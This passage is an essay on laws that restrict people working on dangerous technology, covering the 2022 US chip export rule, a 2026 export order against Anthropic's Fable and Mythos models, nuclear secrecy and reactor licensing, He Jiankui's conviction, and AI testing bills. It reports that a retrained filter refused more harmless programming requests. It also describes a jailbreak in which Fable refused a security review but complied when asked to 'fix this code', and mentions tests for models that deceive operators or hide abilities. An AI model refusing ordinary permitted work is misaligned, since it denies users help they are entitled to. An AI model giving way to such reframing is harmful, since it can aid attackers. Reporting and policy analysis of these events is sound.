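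According to Fuller's *Tech War or Phony War?* (2023), the controls applied to the production of logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, working memory at 18 nanometres or better, and flash memory with 128 or more layers. American equipment for such factories already needed its own licence. The US-person rule extended the controls to Americans who handled foreign equipment. It applied even when a transaction involved no items under American export jurisdiction, according to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022).

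The rule is narrower than commonly thought. Its current text, in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, applies to people who authorise or carry out the delivery of equipment or materials to an advanced factory, or who service the machines. It exempts clerical work, published information and fundamental research. An American who designs chips in Shanghai but never supplies or services anything for such a factory can apparently continue working there.

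The same regulation is much stricter about weapons. A US person needs a licence to perform "any contract, service, or employment" that they know may help someone build chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. BIS must refuse the licence if the help would be material. This comes close to a ban on working in a field, and it applies regardless of employer.

### How firms and individuals reacted

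Companies reacted to the chip rule within days. ASML, the Dutch firm that dominates the market for machines that print circuits onto silicon, told its US employees, including green card holders, to stop serving any customer in China until further notice. It was still working out which factories the rule affected, as Pan, Cao and Qu reported in *ASML, Lam Research rush to pull US engineers out of China*. Lam Research and KLA, two American equipment makers, withdrew engineers who were supporting Chinese clients, including the memory chip maker YMTC.

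Chinese companies did the same with their own American staff. YMTC asked Americans in core technical posts to leave, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TelecomLead's *China’s YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*. Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, told its American engineers to stop research and development immediately, according to a source in Pan's *China’s top chip equipment maker removes US employees from product development*. But a Naura spokesman said the Americans had suspended work only for customers that the rule seemed to cover and were doing other tasks, Mezha.Media reported.

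Several of these firms went further than the rule required, at least at first. When a mistake can be a crime and the wording is new, a cautious company removes everyone who might be covered before studying the details. BIS has since exempted US persons who work for companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries, as long as those companies are not majority-owned by Chinese companies. This rule therefore no longer prevents ASML's American engineers from working in China.

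The Wall Street Journal found only 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies, according to Jeong's *What about US export controls*. Gordon (2022) thought the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives and might force them to choose between their citizenship and their jobs.

Gerald Yin seems to have made that choice. He worked at Lam Research and Applied Materials before founding AMEC, a leading Chinese equipment maker, in 2004. He was a US citizen when the rule appeared. AMEC said its business was normal, the South China Morning Post reported in *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business operating normal*. Some months later, two US citizens left its board for "personal reasons", Zhang's *US directors resign from board of Shanghai-listed chip equipment firm* reported. Two American executives also gave up their status as core technical staff but remained employees,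 Shen reported in *China’s top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*.

Yin gave up his US citizenship and became a Chinese citizen again. Zhang (2025) noted that AMEC disclosed the change in its 2024 annual report without giving a reason. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) adds that he planned to sell a 0.046% stake in the company to pay the resulting taxes. His case shows a limit of personal restrictions that depend on nationality. Changing citizenship freed him from the rule, although moving to another Chinese employer would not have. The rule also never covered Chinese engineers with the same skills.

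### What the rule did to Chinese chipmaking

The effect of losing American staff is hard to separate from the other effects of the controls, because BIS restricted people, machines and AI chips at the same time. A senior YMTC engineer said that some of the departing Americans had been key to the company's breakthroughs in flash memory, according to Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave*. Applied Materials expected the regulations to cut its sales by about $400 million in one quarter, to roughly $6.4 billion, S&P Global (2022) reported, but that estimate does not measure lost expertise.

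According to Liang's *China is 5 gen behind in chip manufacturing due to US sanctions*, Yin called the October 2022 controls a turning point and said that China was at least five generations behind in chip manufacturing. Yin may be right, but he has a commercial interest in the claim because he sells the equipment that China would buy to catch up.

In November 2023, Fuller found that China had made little headway in replacing critical foreign equipment, but that the controls had set back its advanced chipmaking less than people had expected because BIS was approving licences freely. Sales by the large American equipment makers fell for most of a year and then surged. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produced a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which Fuller attributes directly to loose licensing.

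The rule changed what people did almost immediately, but its effect on the industry depended on how BIS later handled applications. An agency that can approve exceptions, which a prohibition would not allow, can weaken its own rule without amending it, much as a company can with a safety policy.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for protecting important software.

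Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting Fable to do something its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct these events from sources on several sides. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

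A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1pm on Friday 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21pm it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer the models to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10pm.

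The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to comply but objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers.

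Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, where talks stalled after a few days and then resumed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic could now supply Mythos, without a licence, to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and that its own foreign staff could use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 American institutions. Fable stayed blocked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

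He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. His letter, which Reuters quotes in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, recorded what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and fix security risks in the models;
- work with the government on standards and releases, including for future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had found, but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It also promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power for government research.

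These promises resemble voluntary commitments because no statute sets out what Anthropic must do to keep them. But the government could send another letter if it thought Anthropic had broken them, and after June the company had good reason to take that possibility seriously. The title of the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), describes the settlement well.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

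David Sacks, an adviser to the president, made the government's case. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. He thought the flaw could help make a "cyber weapon" work. Officials called the order a last resort, and one told Politico that they had been "begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access.

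Officials had other worries. In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

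Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the results trivial. It had told the government about the release beforehand, and American and British officials had tested the safeguards. The company then repeated Amazon's experiment on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

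Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response did not fit what the report contained. According to CEPA (2026), a foreign policy institute, the researchers behind the report took code with known flaws, planted more, and asked Fable to review it for security problems. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. Defenders make such requests every day. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

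The public evidence about this jailbreak favours Anthropic. Its claim is specific and others can test it, while the government published no evidence. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it showed the report to, and the company had a large commercial interest in keeping Fable online.

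Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains why the two sides could agree on the facts and still disagree about the order. Anthropic asked what Fable added to what attackers could already get elsewhere. By that test, blocking a model achieves little if ten others can do the same things. A government might instead ask only whether a model has a dangerous ability. That test is easier to administer and lets the government act before the ability spreads, after which nobody can take it back. But it could justify blocking nearly every frontier model. Officials did not say which test they were using, though one told Axios that no other model had yet reached the level of Mythos.

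### What exactly was the export?

Export law applies only when something is exported. When a user in Paris asks Fable a question, the user receives an answer, but the model stays on a server. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers what the department might have been controlling and finds its legal authority plausible but far from certain.

| Possible export | Fit with existing law | Whom a control would reach |
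|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model | Foreign staff with access to the weights, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code | Arguable, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items | Foreign users who could obtain such outputs |
| Any remote use of the model | Doubtful, because the rules have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online services | Every foreign user |

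A control on weights would have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model, including people it might have needed to fix the jailbreak, but would not have affected the customers the government was worried about. A control on outputs fits the worry about cyberattacks better, but it justifies cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters are too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

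The order apparently reached remote use. Rozenshtein points out that in January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access. The House probably would not have needed to do so if the department clearly had that power already. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He doubted that the legal authorities it relied on applied to a public online service. The order could also raise free speech questions, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

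Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the difficulty to an export control system built to control the movement of things. When a model is online, people abroad can use its capability without possessing the technology. Congress could write a rule for this kind of access, but the Commerce Department had to stretch an old rule to cover it.

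Anthropic complied and negotiated, and Lutnick withdrew the order before any court had considered these arguments. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the 2018 Act exempts decisions under it from the general statute that lets companies challenge federal agencies. Anthropic would have had to argue that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

### The missing standard

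The department has never published a standard for which abilities or test results will lead to an order. Just Security notes that "is informed" letters typically concern particular buyers, whereas this one covered every foreign national in the world. It also says it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic. In May 2025, the department had announced that it would rescind an earlier export rule on advanced AI because the rule burdened companies.

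Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in a dispute when the order was issued. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic was challenging the blacklisting in court. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the order. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can check whether he is right, and a developer that wants to comply cannot know what to change.

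Four members of Congress from both parties put some of these questions to Lutnick on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked for the evidence of a military intelligence risk and whether the department had examined other models by the same standard. They also asked whether it had followed the process, including public notice, that the 2018 Act requires before the government classifies something as a controlled emerging technology. If it had not, the order was fast partly because the department skipped a step that Congress had required.

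Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. An order to one company creates the same problem as that company pausing alone. For two weeks, Anthropic could not sell its best models while its rivals could sell theirs.

### Restrictions by request

The government, without issuing an export order, asked OpenAI to delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model only to a short list of partners that officials had approved. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

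An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review, in which developers could show the government their most advanced models before release. Ten days later, the order to Anthropic showed what might happen to a company that resisted. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer defy the White House. OpenAI may have agreed for its own reasons as well, but a request carries more pressure when it comes from an official who can shut down a product within hours.

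The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information or that the United States might detain them. The reported instructions were guidance, not a formal ban, so it is hard to know whom they cover or what happens to someone who ignores them. They keep knowledge inside China but do not limit what researchers may build there.

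### Powers written for national security

The two cases are convincing evidence that a state can stop identifiable people from doing particular work. With the June order, officials went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day, a strong counterexample to Dean Ball's and Dario Amodei's complaints that government is slow. The 2022 rule took engineers off their jobs within about a week, including some in other countries and at foreign companies. An American engineer in Wuhan could not escape that rule by finding another Chinese employer, whereas a researcher who finds a company's safety policy too strict can leave.

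Both cases rest on powers that Congress and BIS designed to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and those powers are poorly suited to preventing accidents. The June order forbade transfers to foreign persons, but it did not prohibit Anthropic from training a more powerful model or its American employees from using Mythos inside the company. An identical order to OpenAI would not have prohibited the test that led to the July attack on Hugging Face, as long as only US persons ran the test.

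An export order could still cripple a developer, because so many AI researchers are foreign. But it would restrict staff by immigration status, which has nothing to do with how carefully they work. The critics who want law to prevent a catastrophe need a legal power that depends on what a system can do, regardless of who is using it. Some of the bills in Congress would create one.

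## Nuclear weapons and gene-edited babies: research restricted by criminal law

Unlike the export rules, which restrict who may work with a technology mainly by nationality, the laws in two other fields restrict people by what they do. The United States makes it a crime to help build a nuclear weapon without the government's authority, and China makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo. Both laws apply to individual scientists as well as laboratories. Congress passed its first nuclear rules in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. China adopted its rule only after the scientist He Jiankui had produced the first gene-edited babies, in 2018.

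### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines a category of information called restricted data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, this covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is information that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

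Information ordinarily becomes an official secret only when an official decides to classify it, and the government normally has to own or control it first, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* explains. But suppose a physicist who has never worked for the government writes down an idea for a better hydrogen bomb trigger at home. On the US government's reading of the Atomic Energy Act, her notes are restricted data as soon as she writes them, although no official has seen them. Lawyers call such information "born classified" or "born secret". If she passes the notes on with reason to believe that they will help a foreign nation, she commits a crime that carries up to ten years in prison.

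People who need restricted data for their work must have a personnel clearance. Investigators check things like a candidate's finances, criminal record and foreign contacts, and the government must then find that granting access will not endanger national security. The government can also revoke a clearance, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1954 to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He kept his post at a research institute in Princeton and could still publish physics, but he lost his influence on weapons policy.

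When the US government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, part of the case against him was that he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 the energy secretary voided the decision and called the process flawed. Similar vetting for people with access to the weights of frontier models would make theft and sabotage harder, but officials could also use it to remove researchers who criticise a government's AI projects. A clearance system for AI would therefore need an independent appeals process.

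### A licence to work the controls

A company needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor, and each person who works the controls needs their own. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (Part 55) sets out how someone gets and keeps a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The employer trains the candidate, certifies that it needs another operator and asks for the test. A doctor examines the candidate. The candidate must have carried out at least five significant operations that change the reactor's power or the rate of its chain reaction, using either the plant's real controls or a simulator of that plant. The candidate then takes a written examination and a practical test. The company may write and mark the written paper, but the NRC has to approve it. A candidate must wait two months to reapply after a first failure, six months after a second, and two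 years after any later one.

Licensed operators must take a practical test every year, a written examination in each retraining cycle of up to two years, and a medical examination every two years. An operator at a power plant who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must spend 40 hours under supervision before working the controls alone again. The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence if the operator lied in the application, wilfully broke a rule, failed a drug test, or did anything else it considers a hazard to safe operation.

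A reactor operator's licence covers one facility, lasts six years at most and expires when the operator leaves the company. A new employer has to vouch for the operator again. A doctor's licence, by contrast, normally stays valid when the doctor changes hospitals.

Part 55 is still a poor model for licensing researchers, because it covers people who run reactors, not those who study or design them. Students can even work the controls of a research reactor without a licence if a licensed operator is present. An AI version would apply to the staff who launch and supervise the largest training runs, but not to the many people who write papers about machine learning. This would be fairly easy to administer, but deciding what to put in the examination would be harder. Examiners know what a reactor operator should do when a coolant pump fails. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a training run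 that might produce a superintelligence, so a licence might not show that its holder can supervise one competently.

Nuclear law also makes some managers and engineers criminally liable. Under the U.S. Code, directors, officers and employees of a firm that builds a reactor or supplies parts for one can face prison or a fine of up to $25,000 a day if they wilfully break the rules and the violation seriously impairs a basic component, or could have done so if undetected. California's SB 53 has no such penalty for executives who decide to ignore their company's safety policy.

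### The crime of helping to make a bomb

The part of the U.S. Code titled *The Public Health and Welfare* forbids any person, "inside or outside of the United States", to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon, or to make, acquire, possess, export or use one. The ban has an exception for work that the government itself authorises, but a private company cannot apply for permission to develop its own bomb.

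| Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Taking part in developing, making or acquiring an atomic weapon, or attempting or conspiring to do so | 25 years to life in prison, and a fine of up to $2 million |
| Using one in the course of that crime, trying to use it, or possessing it and threatening to use it | 30 years to life, and a fine of up to $2 million |
| Causing a death through any of these crimes | Life in prison, and a fine of up to $2 million |
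| Wilfully breaking a provision of the Act that has no penalty of its own | Up to two years in prison or a fine of up to $5,000, or both; up to 20 years with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation |

Congress made the first of these offences much broader and harsher in 2004. Until then, the ban did not mention acts abroad or taking part in development, and the usual maximum sentence was ten years. The minimum sentence is now longer than the 20-year penalty that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a 2026 bill, proposes for AI.

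American courts can try someone for the crime if it affects interstate or foreign commerce, if an American commits it abroad, if the victim is an American abroad, or if the target is US government property. They can also try anyone who conspires with or assists a person the law already covers. An American who joins a foreign weapons programme therefore commits a crime wherever the work takes place. US law often cannot reach a foreigner who helps his own government at home, just as it could not reach Chinese chip engineers in 2022.

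Because the offence includes conspiracy, prosecutors can act long before anyone builds a bomb. In 2010 they charged Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a physicist who had once worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with conspiring to develop a nuclear weapon for Venezuela. He had left the laboratory more than 20 years earlier, and no contract with it could have bound him for so long. The Venezuelan official he thought he was dealing with was an undercover FBI agent. Mascheroni pleaded guilty to passing on restricted data and to other offences, and was sentenced to five years in prison.

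### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

The government has had much less success keeping bomb designs secret from the public. In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for The Progressive, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had used only unclassified sources, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. His editors wanted to show that official secrecy was futile and kept citizens from debating nuclear policy properly. On 27 February they sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details.

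The department replied that parts of the article were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren first offered to appoint weapons scientists, media representatives and a lawyer as mediators. On 26 March, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication of the disputed parts until the case was over.

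Warren accepted that some of the information was public, but he found that the article also contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, supported the government on this point. Warren feared the article would help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, since building a bomb takes a large, advanced industry and a group of resourceful scientists.

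American courts rarely block publication in advance. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because the Pentagon Papers concerned past events, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied. He reasoned that a mistaken order against the magazine would damage free speech, but people could later repeal a bad law or correct a bad judgment, whereas a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

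Yudkowsky's case for an AI treaty relies on the same asymmetry between correctable and uncorrectable errors. Deciding this way is reasonable under uncertainty, but on its own it would justify suppressing almost anything that somebody called a threat to humanity. A court also needs evidence that the danger is real, and Warren had contradictory sworn statements from the two sides' experts.

The injunction lasted less than six months. In June, Warren held a closed hearing on the magazine's request to lift it, and the government classified his opinion so that the defendants could not read it. Meanwhile, other people were working out the secret on their own. Physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a list of published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia recounts. Charles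 Hansen, a computer programmer, then described the bomb in a letter to another senator.

The Madison Press Connection printed Hansen's letter on a Sunday in September. The Justice Department gave up the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. It also dropped a similar case against a student newspaper in Berkeley. By then, The Progressive had spent $150,000 on lawyers. It printed Morland's article in November.

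### Can the government classify a private idea?

The case did not settle whether the government can classify an idea that private citizens have worked out for themselves. James Goodale, who had represented the New York Times over the Pentagon Papers, explained the government's theory in his column *'Born Classified'* (1979). The government had to show only that the article fitted the Act's definition and that the publisher knew enough about the possible harm, not that anyone had ever classified the information or that it had leaked. Warren accepted this for a preliminary order. After the government gave up, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without deciding the question, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

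The government still claims the power but rarely uses it. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of a process for enriching uranium with lasers. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had been developing the process since 1992, and an American company had bought the rights to evaluate and develop it further. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called this the first use of the power on private information in over 20 years and noted that critics had considered it unconstitutional. The head of the department's classification office and a former head later told the Federation of American Scientists of two other cases, one involving a company's work on laser fusion in the early 1970s.

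Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary can decide that information privately generated in the United States is restricted data, and must do so in writing. Such information is secret from birth in theory, but in practice its secrecy depends on that decision.

Governments can control information much more easily when its owner cooperates. A company that hopes to build enrichment plants needs the government's goodwill and also wants to keep the process from competitors. The Progressive, by contrast, wanted to publish, as did the newspapers that followed it. AI developers already keep their best training methods secret, but many academic researchers publish theirs and would probably resist a rule that made new algorithms secret from the moment they were created. Such a rule would also face constitutional objections.

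### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui taught at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. From 2017 he recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to alter a gene called CCR5 in their embryos. HIV usually enters cells through a protein made by this gene, and some people are born with a mutation that disables the gene. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019.

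The parents did not need gene editing to have healthy children, since clinics can already wash sperm to keep a father from infecting his child. The edits also failed to reproduce the known natural mutation, so nobody could be sure they would protect the girls or cause no other harm. The girls might also pass any changes to their descendants.

He Jiankui worked with little institutional oversight. His university said he had been on unpaid leave and it had known nothing of the experiment. The hospital named on the ethics approval denied having given it. Investigators in Guangdong province concluded that he had organised and funded the project himself and forged the approval. They also found that he had other people take blood tests in place of the fathers, because Chinese rules did not allow men with HIV to use fertility treatment. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, but none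 raised a public alarm. The authorities acted after journalists revealed the experiment in November 2018.

On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. The trial was closed to the public, and the state news agency Xinhua announced the result.

| Defendant | Prison sentence | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui | Three years | 3 million yuan (about $430,000) |
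| Zhang Renli | Two years | 1 million yuan |
| Qin Jinzhou | 18 months, suspended for two years | 500,000 yuan |

The court found that none of the three was a qualified doctor and that they had broken the rules for fame and profit. Chinese authorities also barred them for life from providing fertility treatment and from applying for public research money. These bans did not cover all research, and after his release in 2022, He Jiankui opened a laboratory in Beijing and announced plans to work on gene therapy for living patients.

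### The gap in Chinese law

Illegal medical practice was an awkward charge against He Jiankui, because the scandal had little to do with his lack of a medical qualification. Health ministry rules from 2003 forbade clinics to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction, but breaking them carried only administrative penalties. The Criminal Law did not mention gene-edited embryos, so prosecutors used Article 336, which punishes people who practise medicine without being doctors. A qualified doctor who did the same thing would not have committed this offence. He Jiankui received three years in prison, the maximum when the offender has not seriously harmed a patient.

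China's legislature closed the gap with an amendment to the Criminal Law that took effect on 1 March 2021. It is now a crime, even for someone with a medical licence, to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo into a human or an animal, or a gene-edited or cloned animal embryo into a human, if the circumstances are serious. The penalty is a fine and up to three years in prison, or three to seven years if the circumstances are especially serious.

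The new offence does not cover laboratory research. A scientist may edit an embryo to study its first days and commits this offence only by implanting it. The legislature chose implantation, the last step before a pregnancy. Researchers cannot do this by accident and courts can understand it, so scientists can tell fairly easily whether they are committing the offence.

The law still came too late to protect the three children. The court punished He Jiankui more than a year after the twins were born, and the amendment applies only to later experiments. Punishing people afterwards may deter the next scientist, and making law this way is tolerable when the first violation harms a few people. It would be useless against the catastrophe Yudkowsky describes, because there would be no next time. Nuclear law applies before any explosion, since prosecutors can charge people for planning a weapon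 and inspectors track the material.

### Would similar rules work for AI?

| | Nuclear weapons | Gene-edited babies | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, traceable material | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | None; fertility clinics have embryos, and laboratories can buy the editing tools | Large numbers of advanced chips |
| People able to do it | Many can understand a design, but building one takes a large organisation | Probably thousands, in small teams | Thousands can contribute; far fewer have led a frontier training run |
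| Visibility of a violation | Explosions are obvious, and enrichment plants are hard to hide for long | Almost none until somebody talks | Large data centres are visible, but their computations are not |
| Commercial value | No legal private market | Small so far | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
| Agreement on the harm | Nearly universal | Broad agreement that it is unsafe today | Experts disagree deeply |

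The difficulty of making fissile material probably does more than secrecy to explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design, but they could not have made the plutonium for it. Five countries had the hydrogen bomb when Warren ruled in 1979. Although Morland's article has been public ever since, only a few more have claimed to have one.

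Advanced chips could play a similar part for AI, since the largest training runs need so many of them. But a company can use the same chips for a harmless product, while highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability. Once a model exists, anyone who obtains its weights can copy them, which a thief can't do with uranium, and can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Controls on chips are therefore much more promising for stopping a new training run than for containing a model whose weights have already leaked.

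When research doesn't depend on scarce material, a state has to rely on controlling people, and gene editing shows how hard that is when a small team can do the work. Frontier AI is easier to control for now because a government could identify the few hundred or few thousand people who direct the largest training runs, much as the NRC knows who operates reactors. It could not sensibly license everyone who can train a neural network. If smaller groups learn to build frontier models, or AI systems do more of the research themselves, restrictions on individuals will cover less of the danger.

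He Jiankui kept his experiment secret until he was nearly ready to reveal it. A frontier training run involves many more people and a great deal of electricity, so somebody is likely to notice it, but outsiders cannot tell whether it breaks a rule. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from the street as one serving chatbots. Enforcement would depend on access to records and on staff who are willing to talk. The silence of scientists who knew about He Jiankui's work suggests that protecting whistleblowers may not be enough, and that a law might have to oblige senior staff to report what they know.

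AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons or gene-edited babies because companies have more revenue at stake. No American company loses revenue from the ban on selling hydrogen bombs, and only a few start-ups have so far pursued gene-edited babies. An industry as large as frontier AI will lobby against a prohibition and pay people well to test its limits.

One good reason to make the penalties personal is that a company can treat a fine as a cost of business and can often reimburse an employee who is fined, but it cannot serve an executive's prison sentence. A researcher with valuable equity might accept a small chance of a fine but not the same chance of ten years in prison. However, personal penalties may also lead careful people to avoid lawful work, as some companies did at first under the 2022 chip rule.

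Superintelligence differs from these precedents most clearly in how much experts disagree about the harm. Congress wrote the first Atomic Energy Act after Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb does. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment almost as soon as they heard of it. Some serious researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction, while others think the whole idea is confused. A legislature can act despite this disagreement, but long prison sentences for something that many experts consider harmless would be hard to defend, and juries might be reluctant to convict.

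The disagreement also affects how a legislature can define the crime. The American nuclear offence requires a person to act knowingly. A physicist knows whether she is helping to build a bomb, and an embryologist knows whether the embryo he is implanting has been edited. But a researcher who starts a training run may not know whether it will produce a superintelligence, and the prosecutor won't know either. If the crime were "creating superintelligence", guilty researchers could plead ignorance until it was too late for prosecution to help.

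A better offence would, like the Chinese amendment, prohibit an act that the person can recognise beforehand, such as starting a training run above a compute threshold without approval. Most research would remain legal, as it does under the ban on implanting edited embryos. A threshold clear enough for people to follow would also cover some harmless runs and miss any dangerous ones below it.

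## Bills in Congress for federal approval and emergency stops

Two bills in Congress use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, as do the California, New York and Illinois laws. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would bar developers from releasing a model above the threshold unless they take part in government testing. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Neither bill would create a full licensing system, because a company could still release a model that no official had found safe.

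### Testing as a condition of release

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers of systems above the threshold would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Testers would attack each system as sophisticated criminals might, and some of the tests would be classified. They would collect data on how likely the system is to escape control, deceive its operators or be used as a weapon by a foreign adversary.

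Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that the bill would require developers to submit their models for testing before bringing them to market. But the models would not have to pass. If testers found that a model hid its abilities from them, the department would describe the problem in a formal report and recommend safeguards, but the company could still legally release the model the next day.

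A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no maximum and specifies no other sanction. For a company with revenue of $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day, the minimum fine would be roughly 0.6% of revenue. A judge could impose a much larger fine, but a company might treat the minimum as a fee for skipping the tests.

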